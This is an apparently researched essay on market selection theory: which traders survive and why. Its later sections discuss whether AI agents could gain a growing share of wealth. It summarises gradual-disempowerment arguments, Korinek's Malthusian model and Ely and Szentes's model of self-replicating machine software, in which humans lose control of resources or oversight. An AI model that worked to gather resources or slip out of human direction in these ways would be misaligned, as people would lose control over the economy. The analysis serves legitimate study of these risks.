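Suppose annual growth has a volatility of 2%, the optimist overestimates growth by half a percentage point, and both traders have a risk aversion of 5. When the optimist is nearly broke, it borrows to put 3.5 times its wealth into the risky asset. The table shows how much faster the poor trader's wealth grows than the rich trader's, in percentage points per year.

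| Channel | Optimist is poor, elasticity 0.2 (standard utility) | Optimist is poor, elasticity 1.5 | Accurate trader is poor, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk premium | +0.500 | +0.500 | +0.750 |
| Volatility | −0.225 | −0.225 | −0.025 |
| Saving | −0.900 | +0.563 | +0.063 |
| Total | −0.625 | +0.838 | +0.788 |

With standard utility, the optimist falls further behind and eventually vanishes. With an elasticity of 1.5, it saves enough to recover, which Borovička (2013), an earlier draft, describes as being able to "outsave" its extinction. The accurate trader also recovers when it is poor, mainly because the rich optimist has made the risky asset too expensive and the accurate trader profits by betting against that asset. Both therefore survive, and wealth moves back and forth between them indefinitely.

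Other values of risk aversion lead to different outcomes. With an elasticity of about 1.5 and the same mistaken belief, QuantEcon finds that:

- Below a risk aversion of about 0.39, either trader may take over, depending on luck. Whoever falls behind makes such large bets that it usually falls further behind.
- Between 0.39 and 1.47, the accurate trader takes over.
- Between 1.47 and about 10.7, both survive.
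- Above 10.7, the optimist takes over.

The optimist wins at the top of this range because very cautious traders hardly bet against each other, so it loses little by betting badly. It also still holds slightly more of the risky asset, and the reward for holding that asset rises with risk aversion. In the formulas, the volatility term shrinks towards zero as γ rises, while the risk premium term stays at *e*.

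More generally, both traders can survive only if risk aversion is greater than one divided by the elasticity. Luck can decide the winner only if risk aversion is less than that. An elasticity above one helps a poor optimist recover but isn't necessary, since the optimist in the example can recover with an elasticity of 0.5 if risk aversion is above 9.56.

A trader can be badly wrong and still survive. With a risk aversion of 5 and any elasticity above 1.2, both traders survive in the limit of extreme optimism or extreme pessimism. Moderate pessimists can also survive, but under narrower conditions than optimists, because they give up the risk premium.

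How much this matters for real markets depends on whether people have such preferences. Borovička calls these preference values plausible because researchers use them in models that fit asset prices. A model's fit to prices is weaker evidence than direct measurements of how people save when they expect higher returns.

Dindo (2019), in *Survival in Speculative Markets*, reached similar conclusions with a different method and gave examples in which saving plays no part, because all traders have an elasticity of one and equal discount factors and so save the same fraction of their wealth. If they are more risk averse than the Kelly rule requires, a moderate optimist can still beat an accurate trader because its optimism offsets its caution. These results persist after small changes in beliefs, attitudes to risk or the growth of the economy.

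### Investors who dislike unknown odds

Some people avoid bets when they don't know the odds, even if they would accept a similar bet with known odds. *Living with ambiguity* (Condie, 2008) studies how such investors fare against ordinary traders with correct beliefs. Suppose an investor knows only that the chance of rain is between 0.5 and 0.7, and judges every bet by the worst probability in that range. The investor values a bet on rain as if the chance of rain were 0.5, and a bet on dry weather as if the chance of dry weather were 0.3. If a contract that pays $1 for rain costs 60 cents and one that pays $1 for dry weather costs 40 cents, the investor buys neither.

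The investor's range includes the true probability of 0.6, but it may still not survive. Blume and Easley explain that the outcome depends on whether total resources are risky. If there is the same amount to consume whether or not it rains, the investor can avoid all bets and keep its wealth, so it survives but has no effect on prices. If the harvest depends on the rain, somebody has to bear that risk and earns a premium for doing so. An investor that refuses to bear any of it falls behind those that do. An investor that accepts some of it acts as if the worst case were true, and loses money just as a trader with wrong beliefs does.

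Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012), in *Survival with Ambiguity*, objected that always assuming the worst is an extreme form of caution. They also noted that Condie's cautious investors know less than their rivals, which might explain their losses. In their own model, the cautious investors and their rivals have the same information, and the dislike of unknown odds can vary in strength. This dislike makes investors act as if their beliefs were wrong, but it can also make them save more. If it weakens in a particular way as they get richer, the extra saving gives them a positive chance of surviving and affecting prices. If it stays the same in absolute terms, they don't save more, and on average they vanish.

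### Firms that pay out their profits

The original selection argument, which was about firms, faces a similar problem. Blume and Easley describe a 1999 paper by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner about firms with uncertain earnings. Firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends, giving less weight to later ones, are almost certain to fail within a finite time, while firms that follow some other rules have a positive chance of surviving forever.

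These firms fail because money paid out to shareholders can't cover later losses. If a firm pays out everything above a certain reserve, a long enough run of bad luck will eventually use up that reserve. A firm that keeps more of its profits pays its owners less than it could, but it is more likely to last because its reserves may grow faster than bad luck drains them.

Dutta and Radner also allow new firms to enter and find that long-lived firms can attract investors' money. If new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, then after a long time practically none of the surviving firms will have been maximising profits. This contradicts Friedman's argument that economists can treat surviving firms as profit maximisers. The result doesn't depend on forecasting errors, since a firm can know the odds perfectly and still fail by paying out too much.

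### When accuracy still decides

Defenders of the market selection hypothesis can accept all of these results, because each one relaxes an assumption of the basic theorem. Where those assumptions hold, accuracy still decides who survives among equally patient traders. Accuracy also decides who survives in a growing economy if everyone has the same standard utility function and relative risk aversion is bounded. Borovička (2011), an early version of the same paper, explained this second case by saying that rich traders behave like scaled-up versions of poor ones. The shared preferences must also tie risk aversion to the willingness to shift consumption over time, since Borovička's traders have identical preferences too and that alone isn't enough.

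Some of the exceptions also require unusual behaviour. Few economists would want to base a theory of markets on relative risk aversion that rises without limit as wealth grows, because a sufficiently rich person would then refuse to stake 1% of their wealth at even odds on a bet they had a 99% chance of winning.

The patience example seems to matter less in a market with many traders. If resources are bounded and at least one of the most patient traders also has correct beliefs, no trader can have a higher survival index than that one. A worse forecaster can win only if it is more patient than every accurate trader, which becomes less likely as the number of traders grows, provided that patience and accuracy are unrelated.

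But beliefs can affect how much people save. When the elasticity is above one, Borovička's poor optimist saves more than an accurate trader because it overestimates its returns. Adding more traders wouldn't remove that advantage, because the biggest savers would tend to be wrong about what their savings would earn.

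## The case that market structure protects less accurate investors

The theorem that wealth shifts to more accurate traders assumes that traders can bet on any event, stake all their future earnings and trade forever. In practice, people can't bet on most events or sell their future wages, and their trading ends when they die. They can also own a share of the whole market without forecasting anything. Each of these facts can stop wealth from shifting to better forecasters, or at least limit how much the worse ones lose.

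### Missing markets

A trader can profit from somebody else's mistake only if they can bet against it. Blume and Easley give an example in which they can't. Two traders save by buying an asset that always doubles their money, and they can't invest in anything else. One knows the return, while the other is certain that the asset will triple their money. Both have standard utility with an elasticity of two, so they save more when they expect a higher return. With the discount factor in the example, the accurate trader saves a quarter of its wealth each period and the optimist saves three eighths.

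The optimist and the accurate trader earn the same return, so the optimist's wealth grows by 50% relative to the accurate trader's each period. If they start with equal wealth, the accurate trader has less than 2% of their combined wealth after ten periods.

If traders could also buy and sell an Arrow security that paid only when the asset tripled, the accurate trader could exploit this mistake by selling it to the optimist, since it would never pay. Blume and Easley admit that their example is contrived, but in a more complicated version, adding the missing security also reverses the outcome and the optimist vanishes. Without that security, their optimist can win with ordinary preferences because it has no bad bets to make up for, whereas Borovička's optimist traded in complete markets and had to save enough to offset its bad bets.

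Missing markets can also ruin someone who makes no mistakes. Beker and Chattopadhyay (2009), in *Consumption Dynamics in General Equilibrium*, describe an economy with two people: a worker whose income is uncertain but never stops, and an investor who starts with some wealth and never earns a wage. They can trade only one asset, which pays more when the worker's income is high. They are equally patient and both know the true odds, so in a complete market both would survive. With only this asset to trade, if the investor has log utility and the worker has a different constant relative risk aversion, the investor vanishes with probability one.

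The investor spends a fixed fraction of its wealth and reinvests the rest, so its wealth is multiplied each period by the discount factor times the asset's payoff divided by its price. The worker also trades the asset, but only at a price where its discounted return, weighted by how much the worker values extra consumption at the time, averages one. Because these weighted returns vary around an average of one, their product shrinks towards zero over time, for the same reason that a gambler who bets too much goes broke. The weights can't fall to zero, because the worker never consumes more than the economy's total resources. The product of the discounted returns must therefore shrink towards zero, and the investor's wealth shrinks with it.

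The investor still vanishes if it is slightly more patient than the worker, or if the worker's beliefs are slightly wrong. Beker and Chattopadhyay conclude that no measure of accuracy can determine who survives in such markets. More generally, they find that if markets with two traders and one asset stay incomplete and beliefs meet mild conditions, either one trader vanishes or each trader's consumption repeatedly falls arbitrarily close to zero.

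*Wealth Dynamics in a Bond Economy with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Cogley, Sargent and Tsyrennikov, 2013) compares the same two kinds of people in different markets. One kind knows how incomes in the economy behave, and the other learns this using Bayes' rule. In complete markets, the learner loses wealth. If they can trade only a risk-free bond, the learner gains wealth and the better-informed person ends up as deep in debt as the rules allow, though both survive. A bond pays the same amount whatever happens, so knowing the odds better helps little in trading it, and wealth depends on who saves more. The learner probably saves more because they are less sure about the future and have more reason to build a reserve.

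Even when a market exists, some people may not take part in it. *Existence of an equilibrium with limited stock market participation and power utilities* (2024) studies an economy in which one of two investors can't hold stocks. It proves that neither investor's share of consumption reaches zero at any finite date. This result is weaker than survival, because a share that halves every year never reaches zero but still shrinks toward it.

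### Borrowing limits

At an interest rate of 3%, wages of $50,000 a year for the next 40 years are worth about $1.16 million today. In the basic theorem, someone who expects to earn those wages could bet the whole sum on bad forecasts. In practice, hardly anyone would accept future wages as a stake, so a person with $20,000 in savings can lose only about $20,000.

Beker and Chattopadhyay prove a version of this, assuming that debts have a fixed ceiling and that incomes move between a limited number of levels with fixed probabilities. For most patterns of income, someone whose income always stays above some positive amount can't vanish, however impatient or mistaken they are. To vanish, they would have to pay practically their whole income to creditors forever, so their debt would have to stay at exactly the level where the payments use up their income. With slightly less debt, they would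 have something left to consume, and with slightly more, the debt would grow until it hit the ceiling.

The result depends on how incomes behave. In the same paper, Beker and Chattopadhyay construct economies in which incomes depend on all past events, and a person's consumption can shrink toward zero even though their income never falls below a positive minimum.

Borrowing limits can matter even when people can bet on every outcome. Tsyrennikov's *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Wealth Distribution and Asset Markets with Risk of Default* models traders who can buy every Arrow security but can also default, so they can borrow only as much as they would choose to repay. Traders are always at these limits, and their financial wealth is volatile because they have so many opportunities to speculate.

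Borrowing limits do more to protect people's consumption than their economic control. Someone who loses all their savings and lives on wages has survived by Blume and Easley's definition, but owns almost nothing and has little effect on asset prices. The protection also ends if the person stops earning wages.

### Copying the market price

An investor can also avoid losing to better forecasters by dividing its savings in proportion to market prices instead of forecasting. In the rain market, if the rain contract costs 55 cents and the dry contract 45 cents, the investor puts 55% of its savings on rain and 45% on dry weather. Each dollar saved returns the fraction bet on the actual weather divided by the price of that contract, which here is one dollar whatever the weather. The investor's new wealth is therefore its old wealth times the fraction it saved.

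Traders' savings all go into the pool and the winners collect the whole pool, so the market's new total wealth is also its old total wealth times the average fraction saved. If the copier saves at that average rate, its share of wealth never changes.

In the earlier example, trader A correctly puts the chance of rain at 0.6 and trader B puts it at 0.5. Suppose investor C joins them and each of the three invests $100. C knows nothing about the weather and copies the market price, so it puts $55 on rain and $45 on dry weather, and gets $100 back either way. All of A's gains come from B. In the long run, B's share of the wealth falls toward zero, A's rises toward two thirds, and C keeps its one third.

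This is consistent with the theorem that less accurate traders vanish. As A gets richer, the price moves towards A's belief, and C's bets move with it. C's forecasts improve so quickly that A never gets more than twice as rich as C.

Index funds do something similar with stocks. They hold each company in proportion to its market value, so their investors keep pace with the market no matter who does best in it. But an investor who spends one percentage point more of their wealth each year than the average investor will lose half their share in about 70 years, and a 1% annual fund fee has roughly the same effect. An index fund also covers only the assets in its index. If private companies grow faster than listed ones, the fund's investors keep their share of the stock market but lose some of their share of the economy.

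Everyone's attitude to risk partly determines whether a copier saves at the average rate. *Markets with heterogeneous beliefs* (Massari, 2017) studies a copier in a market where everyone is equally patient, has the same constant risk aversion and chooses how much to save. With log utility, the copier neither vanishes nor ends up with all the wealth. It can end up with all the wealth if everyone is more risk averse than that, and it can vanish if everyone is less risk averse.

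The copier thinks that prices are right, while traders with their own opinions think they have found bargains and expect higher returns. These traders save less than the copier if their elasticity is below one, and more if it is above one. This difference in saving determines the copier's long-run outcome only if the lead among the other traders keeps changing forever, because once one of them has won permanently, no disagreement remains to affect saving.

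Copying the richest trader is much more dangerous than copying the price. Suppose rainy and dry days alternate, and one trader always puts the chance of rain at two thirds while another puts it at one third. An imitator copies whichever is richer and splits its bets evenly when they are equally rich. After a rainy day, the trader who favours rain is ahead, so the imitator puts two thirds of its money on rain just before a dry day. Over two days, each trader's probabilities for the actual weather multiply to 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9. The imitator's multiply to 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6, so it loses a quarter of its wealth relative to either trader every two days.

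Massari proves that this kind of imitator vanishes whenever the lead keeps changing between traders whose beliefs stay clearly different, even if trading is free. The imitator always switches a little too late, and its losses add up. People who move their savings into whichever fund has recently done best face the same problem.

### Paying for information

If every trader copied the price, it would have no connection to the weather. The price is an average of traders' bets, and any price would then equal that average.

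Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz made a related argument in 1980 about information that costs money. If prices reflected everything that informed traders knew, people could learn it for free from prices, and nobody would pay for it. But if nobody paid for it, prices wouldn't reflect it, and buying it would become profitable again. The market can settle only where prices reflect part of what informed traders know and those traders' gains just cover what they spent on the information.

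Some people must therefore forecast better than the market and earn more from trading, but they don't necessarily get richer than everyone else. Suppose a fund spends 1% of its assets each year on research, which lets it earn one percentage point more than an index fund before costs. The fund's share of wealth doesn't grow, because the money it wins from other traders goes to analysts and data suppliers. Its share would grow if it could get the same information more cheaply than its rivals.

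Blume and Easley describe two studies of who survives when traders have different information. Emanuela Sciubba (2005) used a version of Grossman and Stiglitz's market and found that uninformed traders survive when informed traders have to pay for their information. George Mailath and Alvaro Sandroni (2003) studied log-utility traders who receive signals of different quality and share the market with noise traders. They found that better-informed traders can drive out less-informed ones, but whether they do depends on the amount of noise as well as the quality of the information.

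Noise makes prices harder to interpret. If a price rises, an outsider can't tell whether informed traders or noise traders are buying, so the informed traders keep some of their advantage. Blume and Easley called Mailath and Sandroni's model "a very elaborate example" and wrote in 2008 that economists could say little about selection among traders with different information.

### Finite lives and new entrants

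Accurate forecasters may also die before they profit from their accuracy. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi-Non-Ergodicity & Wealth Inequality* (Bouchaud and Farmer, 2020) models people who have about 50 years left to live on average. Everyone receives the same income and can bet each week on an event with two possible outcomes. When someone dies, a newcomer with a random opinion and no savings takes their place.

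The event could be an influential journalist writing an optimistic article about the economy, which is more likely when the public is optimistic. Its true probability is the average of everybody's opinions. The market price is also an average of opinions, but it gives more weight to rich people's. Since the true probability keeps changing, people estimate it mainly from outcomes over the past year or so.

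Bouchaud and Farmer simulated a million people over 300 years. The probability implied by prices was usually within 1% of the true one, but the gap sometimes exceeded 15%. If everyone had agreed, they would all have had the same wealth, counting the value of their future income. Instead, the median person had 39% of that amount, and a person at the 99.9th percentile had about 50 times as much.

The richest people in the simulation had made bold bets that happened to pay off, and were not the best forecasters. People whose opinions are close to the truth today would become rich if they lived long enough, but they tend to die before that happens.

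To see why 50 years isn't long enough, suppose an event has a 51% chance of happening each week and a contract on it costs 50 cents. Someone who knows the true chance and bets on it by the Kelly rule every week for 50 years will typically finish with about 1.7 times as much as someone who copies the price. But luck typically multiplies or divides that by about 2.8, so the better forecaster has about a 30% chance of finishing with less than the copier.

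The simulation is a weak test of whether more accurate forecasters gain wealth, because everyone in it forms opinions by the same rule and nobody is much better informed than anyone else. It also excludes inheritance. If heirs received both the money and the forecasting method, selection could continue across generations, and a company, a fund or an AI system need not die at all. Individual poor forecasters in the simulation still lose money, but newcomers who also forecast poorly keep replacing them.

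### The dispute over noise traders

Some economists have argued that noise traders can compete successfully even with rational traders who never die. In a 1990 paper, Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann showed that noise traders can move prices and earn higher expected returns than rational traders. Betting against noise traders is risky even when they are wrong, because their opinions change unpredictably and may become more wrong before the rational trader has to sell. If noise traders hold more of this risk than others are willing to, they may earn more on average.

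Blume and Easley point out that the model can't show whether noise traders survive, because it fixes their number. A high expected return doesn't guarantee survival, since Kelly's gambler has one when he bets everything each time, yet he eventually goes broke.

De Long and colleagues tried to show in 1991 that noise traders survive. In this second model, each asset's return has a part common to all assets and a part specific to that asset. Noise traders underestimate the asset-specific risk, take on too much of it and so earn higher average returns. Any one of them will probably fail, but a few do so well that noise traders as a group gain a larger share of wealth.

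One of Blume and Easley's two objections is that traders in the model don't affect prices, so they aren't really trading with each other. If noise traders held most of the wealth in a real market, prices would reflect their beliefs, and rational traders might be able to profit from the noise traders' mistakes.

The other objection concerns the few traders who get lucky. Suppose each trader bets repeatedly on their own coin, which lands heads 60% of the time, and each dollar bet correctly returns two dollars. Informed traders put 60% of their money on heads and 40% on tails. Noise traders are overconfident and put 80% on heads and 20% on tails. The table shows how each toss changes their money.

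| | Informed trader | Noise trader |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | × 1.2 | × 1.6 |
| Tails | × 0.8 | × 0.4 |
| Average growth | +4% | +12% |
| Typical long-run growth | +2% | −8% |

If there were infinitely many noise traders, enough of them would always be lucky to keep the group's wealth growing by 12% per toss, and the group would end up with all the wealth. With any finite number, every noise trader eventually falls behind, and the group's share goes to zero. De Long and colleagues in effect take the number of traders to infinity first, then time. Blume and Easley reply that time has to come first, because "Infinities do not exist in real economies."

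Blume and Easley are right about the long run, but the outcome they predict can take a long time to appear. With the numbers in the table, a million noise traders would probably still have more money than a million informed traders after 300 tosses, because a few of the noise traders would have tossed extraordinarily many heads. This depends on the noise traders betting on separate coins. If they all make the same mistake, such as buying into the same bubble, they win and lose together, and no lucky minority raises the group's total.

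*Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (Zhang, 2026) suggests another way for less accurate investors to last. In this model, disciplined traders profit from the mistakes of careless ones. Careless traders also benefit from disciplined ones, who trade with them and keep prices close to true values. Each group therefore does best when it is rare, and the market settles at a mixture of the two.

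Trading costs affect the long-run mix of disciplined and careless traders. In Zhang's numerical example, disciplined trading costs more than careless trading, and 37.5% of traders are disciplined in the long run. If the two cost the same, 62.5% would be. Careless traders would disappear only if disciplined trading became cheaper than careless trading by a large enough margin. Zhang treats the possible effect of AI as a cost change of this kind.

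The size of that margin depends on how much careless traders gain from having disciplined ones around. Zhang assumes this gain instead of deriving it, and the model doesn't include prices. If the two groups mostly harm each other, whichever group is common enough at the start takes over.

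## The case that AI agents would take a growing share of wealth

Traders who forecast badly can keep their wealth if they save more than better forecasters, if the better forecasters are too cautious or die too soon, or if nobody can bet against the bad forecasts. Wages can also keep bad forecasters from losing everything. AI could weaken each of these protections. An agent that forecast better than people, spent almost nothing, chose its risks to maximise growth and never died would have nearly every trait that helps a trader in the theorems.

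In *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents* (Darden School of Business), the economist Anton Korinek warns that superintelligent machines, or people who have enhanced themselves with technology, could command more and more of the economy's scarce resources. His argument is about production and doesn't use market selection theory. The steps below about accuracy, copying and wages are argued for in published work, but those about saving, risk-taking, lifespan and new markets are mostly inferences from the theorems.

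### Accuracy, saving and risk

An AI agent can gain from market selection if it forecasts better than the traders it competes with, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI systems will eventually make better investment decisions than people. Their gains would depend on their rivals, since traders with the same beliefs can't profit from each other's mistakes. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) hypothesizes that a trader's profits rise with its own intelligence and fall as the average intelligence in the market rises. If so, AI agents would gain most while many people still traded on their own judgement.

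AI agents could also save more. People have to cover their living expenses, but an agent needs to pay only for computing, data and fees. If it reinvests the rest, it acts like a very patient trader, whatever its motives. Suppose AI agents start with 1% of all wealth and spend 1% of their wealth each year, while people own the other 99% and spend 4%. If both earn the same return and have no other income, the agents will own half of all wealth after about 150 years, even if they forecast no better than people. If the agents also earn one percentage point more, it will take about 115 years.

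An agent's running costs may take a smaller share of its wealth as that wealth grows. If it costs $50,000 a year to run, it spends 5% of its wealth when it has $1 million and 0.05% when it has $100 million. But its wealth can only build up like this if it keeps its earnings. If its owner withdraws them to buy a house, the agent's growth depends more on the owner's willingness to save than on its own.

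Designers can also choose an agent's attitude to risk. Kelly's gambler, whose tips were right 60% of the time at even odds, bet 20% of his money each time to make it grow as fast as possible. Someone with the same tips and a risk aversion of 3 would bet only about 7%. After 100 bets, the Kelly gambler would typically have 7.5 times his starting amount, and the cautious one about three times. An agent that follows the Kelly rule could pull ahead of cautious people who know just as much.

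AI agents won't necessarily follow that rule. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note that developers increasingly want agents that can carry out general instructions, such as turning $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. An agent that tried to do this by trading would have to take enormous risks, and if it had no edge over the market and couldn't borrow, it would have at most about a 10% chance of succeeding. Most agents with such instructions would soon lose their money. The agents that survived would tend to be those that were lucky or had more cautious instructions.

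### Lifespan, copying and new markets

A program need not die, so a small forecasting advantage has more time to outweigh luck. Copying the program can achieve the same thing faster. In the earlier example, someone who bet every week at 50 cents on an event with a 51% chance still had about a 30% chance of being behind a price copier after 50 years. Suppose instead that ten copies of an agent share one pool of money, and each bets every week on a different, unrelated event at the same price and with the same chance. Their chance of being behind after 50 years is about 5%, because together they make as many bets in that time as a single bettor makes in 500 years. This advantage disappears if the copies all make the same mistake at the same time.

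Copying can also spread successful methods. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) set up markets of 20 AI agents that used the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. In each round, every agent earned 100 units of currency for answering an arithmetic question. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one. A language model wrote the newcomer's instructions by rewording those of one of the five most profitable agents.

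In one market, an agent lost 500 units for each wrong answer, so it had to be right at least 80% of the time to break even. Average accuracy rose from 37% to 94% in 25 rounds, even though the agents had no memory and never found out whether their answers were right. Selection may not explain the whole rise. When the researchers replaced agents at random instead, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%, although that rise could have been due to chance.

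In another market, agents paid nothing for wrong answers but paid for every token (a fragment of text) they produced. Accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that wrote out less of their reasoning saved money but made more mistakes. Markets can thus select quickly among AI agents without selecting the accurate ones, because accuracy spreads only if it earns more than it costs.

New markets could expose more of people's mistakes. Prediction markets let people bet on more events, such as elections, by trading contracts on them. Smart contracts, programs that pay automatically when agreed conditions are met, could do the same. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) write that AI agents may come to negotiate with each other far more often than people could. Such agents could probably also arrange bets too small or complicated for people to bother with.

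Kulveit and colleagues recommend investing in forecasting tools to help people anticipate and steer the future. One such tool is the conditional prediction market, which estimates what would happen if a given event occurred. But if AI systems forecast better than people, these markets would give them another way to win people's money, which could make their share of wealth grow faster.

But better agents could shrink some markets. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) notes that buyers who reason correctly about what sellers might be hiding may refuse to trade. In its simulation, the same AI agents gained or lost depending on the market's rules.

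### Wages

Korinek argues that AI could remove the protection that wages provide. In AEI's *5 Quick Questions for Economist Anton Korinek on AI*, he says that both sides can gain from a trade without the weaker side earning enough to live on. He is responding to the objection that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, and so can gain from trade by specialising in whatever they are least bad at.

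Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, models people and machines in the same way. Both supply labour, use up resources to maintain themselves, and multiply when they get more than they need. In the simplest version, they can do the same work at different speeds, and they share a fixed resource such as land. Machines multiply until each earns only enough to cover its upkeep. If a machine costs $10,000 a year to maintain and does the work of five people, a person can then earn no more than $2,000 a year. This limit falls as machines become more productive.

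In the general version, both the value of human labour and the number of people shrink towards zero if machines keep becoming more productive, unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- AI systems have no property rights, so people receive all the income from land and other fixed resources.
- AI systems have no use for any of the fixed resources that go into the goods people consume.
- AI systems need something that can't be produced without human labour.

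If machines could do all human work, human labour would no longer be needed, and data centres already use land and energy that people also want. That leaves property rights as the most plausible protection for people in Korinek's model.

Losing wages would also make people spend their savings faster. Someone with $500,000 in savings who earns and spends $40,000 a year can leave the savings alone. Without the wage, they would use up 8% of their savings in the first year to maintain the same standard of living. In the theorems' terms, automation would make people behave as if they had become much less patient.

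### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy serves people mainly because it depends on them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and labour has received about 60% of GDP for over a century. People can reliably buy coffee, for example, because they have money, and most of them have money because they can do useful work. They can also influence companies through strikes and boycotts, but Kulveit and colleagues think everyday work and spending matter more. If AI did the work, workers would lose most of their income, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

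They expect competition to bring this about even if nobody intends it. Companies that insist on close human oversight may be slower than their rivals and lose business to them. AI labour is also easier to expand, because a company can copy an AI system but has to train each human expert for years. Companies that employ people have to cover minimum wages, safety standards and social security contributions, but they face few equivalent costs when they use AI systems. Once people expect AI to take over a job, they have less reason to learn it, which makes them easier to replace.

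In the milder of two outcomes the paper describes, people live well on investments or government payments, but AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions and control a growing share of resources. In the more severe one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though the economy as a whole is rich.

This argument barely depends on forecasting. Kulveit and colleagues mention AI's ability to predict market trends in one sentence, as one of several reasons for companies to delegate decisions to it, and they don't use the theory of market selection among traders. The process they describe is closer to Alchian's account of firms, in which companies with suitable practices survive regardless of what their managers intended.

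Market selection theory suggests that people who live on investments could also lose out. If they forecast worse than AI agents or spend a larger share of their wealth, their share of the economy's capital could shrink, even if no AI system ever replaced a worker. But they could avoid losing through bad forecasts by relying on market prices instead of their own predictions, for instance by holding an index fund. Workers whose jobs disappear have no such easy defence. The argument about wages therefore seems stronger than the one about forecasting, though the two effects could combine if people without wages had to sell their investments to live.

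Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that Kulveit and colleagues understate their case. He adds the assumption that owners will increasingly stop directing their AI systems because the systems work more efficiently on their own. Suppose that everyone has a superintelligent assistant that obeys only its user. Some people approve each of their assistant's decisions, while others give it money and a goal and leave it alone. If the second group does better, the first group has to do the same or fall behind. People then lose control even though no AI system disobeys its user or conspires with other systems.

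Whether the second group does better depends on how many costly mistakes human approval prevents. A fund might give up one percentage point of return each year by having people check its trades. If the checks prevent a 2% annual chance of losing half the fund's money, they are worth the cost, because that risk would reduce long-run growth by about 1.4 percentage points a year. If the agent becomes reliable enough to cut the chance to 1%, the risk would reduce growth by only about 0.7 points, and the fund would grow faster without the checks. Mowshowitz's scenario therefore becomes more likely as AI agents become more reliable.

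### When wealth buys better agents

In the basic theorems, a trader's accuracy doesn't depend on its wealth. But if money can buy better forecasts, a trader who gets ahead can use the gains to get further ahead. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind warn of such a "dangerous feedback loop", in which rich people and companies could afford better agents, use them to earn more money, and spend that money on even better agents.

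*Agentic Inequality* (Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between having an agent at all, having a good one and having many. It argues that these advantages compound, since someone with many good agents can do things that someone with a single weak one can't. AI companies often charge more for better reasoning or faster responses. Large firms may also benefit from a feedback loop in which customer data improves their agents and the better agents attract more customers.

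If a better agent costs the same for everyone, richer users gain more from it. Suppose it costs an extra $2,400 a year and raises the return on its user's investments by half a percentage point. Someone with less than $480,000 invested would lose money by paying for it, while someone with $10 million invested would gain $47,600 a year after the extra cost.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides some evidence that better agents get better results. For a week, 69 of the AI company's employees let agents buy and sell their belongings in an online marketplace. In some versions of the market, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model, or Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. For the same item, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, compared with an average price of about $20. The employees gave the two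 models' deals almost identical fairness ratings, so people with a worse agent may not realise they are losing out.

The experiment tested only half of the loop, because everyone received the same $100 budget and nobody could use their gains to buy a better agent. Haggling over a used bicycle also differs from investing in a large market, where a buyer usually pays about the same price as everyone else.

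Sharp and colleagues acknowledge that cheaper computing could weaken the loop. If extra intelligence adds little to performance on many tasks, inexpensive agents may be good enough for most people. Both papers also present the loop as a source of inequality between people and between companies. The loop wouldn't by itself transfer wealth from people to AI.

### Whether the gains go to the AI

AI agents can take a growing share of wealth only if they own what they earn or control how it is used. Korinek (2026), in *AI and the Economics of Decision-Making*, describes AI as moving from tool to adviser to agent to autonomous actor. The case depends on AI reaching the last stage, or at least on people no longer deciding what happens to the money.

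*Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) gives a small model in which two people can buy services from each other or from an AI agent. The first person gets a benefit of 100 from spending a dollar on the AI's services and 5 from spending it on the second person's. The AI spends all its income on itself, so a dollar paid to it never comes back to the first person. A dollar paid to the second person does, because the second person prefers the first person's services to the AI's. If each purchase takes one period, the first person does better by avoiding the AI as long as their discount factor is above about 0.975, because the repeated benefits of 5 are then worth more than a single benefit of 100.

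In an economy with millions of people, someone who spends money on other people's work gets almost none of it back, so they would have much less reason to avoid the AI. The trap exists only because the AI keeps the money it earns. If it had an owner who spent its earnings on other people's work, the money would keep circulating among people.

AI systems could also direct resources towards themselves without owning anything. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which people own all the firms and the electricity supply. Firms use machines whose software splits the machines' output between new machines and goods for people. The new machines inherit the software. Occasionally, an error makes a machine put slightly more of its output into new machines, so its version of the software spreads faster.

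If buyers could see exactly what each machine's software did, they would pay less for faulty machines, and firms would stop using them. But when buyers have to judge machines from imperfect signals of performance, a very small error barely affects a machine's price and still helps its software spread. Many such errors can add up. Ely and Szentes show that unless the software is perfectly transparent, the only stable outcome is one in which machines produce nothing but more machines and people consume nothing, even though people still own every firm. This requires machines to pass on their software without anyone correcting it, but it doesn't require them to forecast well or want wealth.

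## The case that human owners would keep the wealth

When a trading program makes a million dollars, the money goes into an account that belongs to a person, a company or a fund. The program owns none of it, just as a combine harvester owns none of the wheat it cuts. If that stays true, market selection will move wealth from people whose AI systems forecast worse to people whose systems forecast better. This could make people extremely unequal, but all the wealth would still belong to people.

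### Who receives the income

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* disputes the claim that people will lose economic influence once they stop earning wages. It argues that the income workers used to earn has to go to somebody, and that if AI systems earn no wages, it all becomes income from capital, which people own. The owners don't need to be good investors, because AI can invest for them.

*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests, however, that the human owner of a company run by AI might find it worthwhile to pay the AI a salary by letting it use some company assets for its own goals. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that AIs would gain little from wages. As in Korinek's model, competition among AI workers could push their wages down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. If they earned more, governments could tax the income at over 50% and give the money to people.

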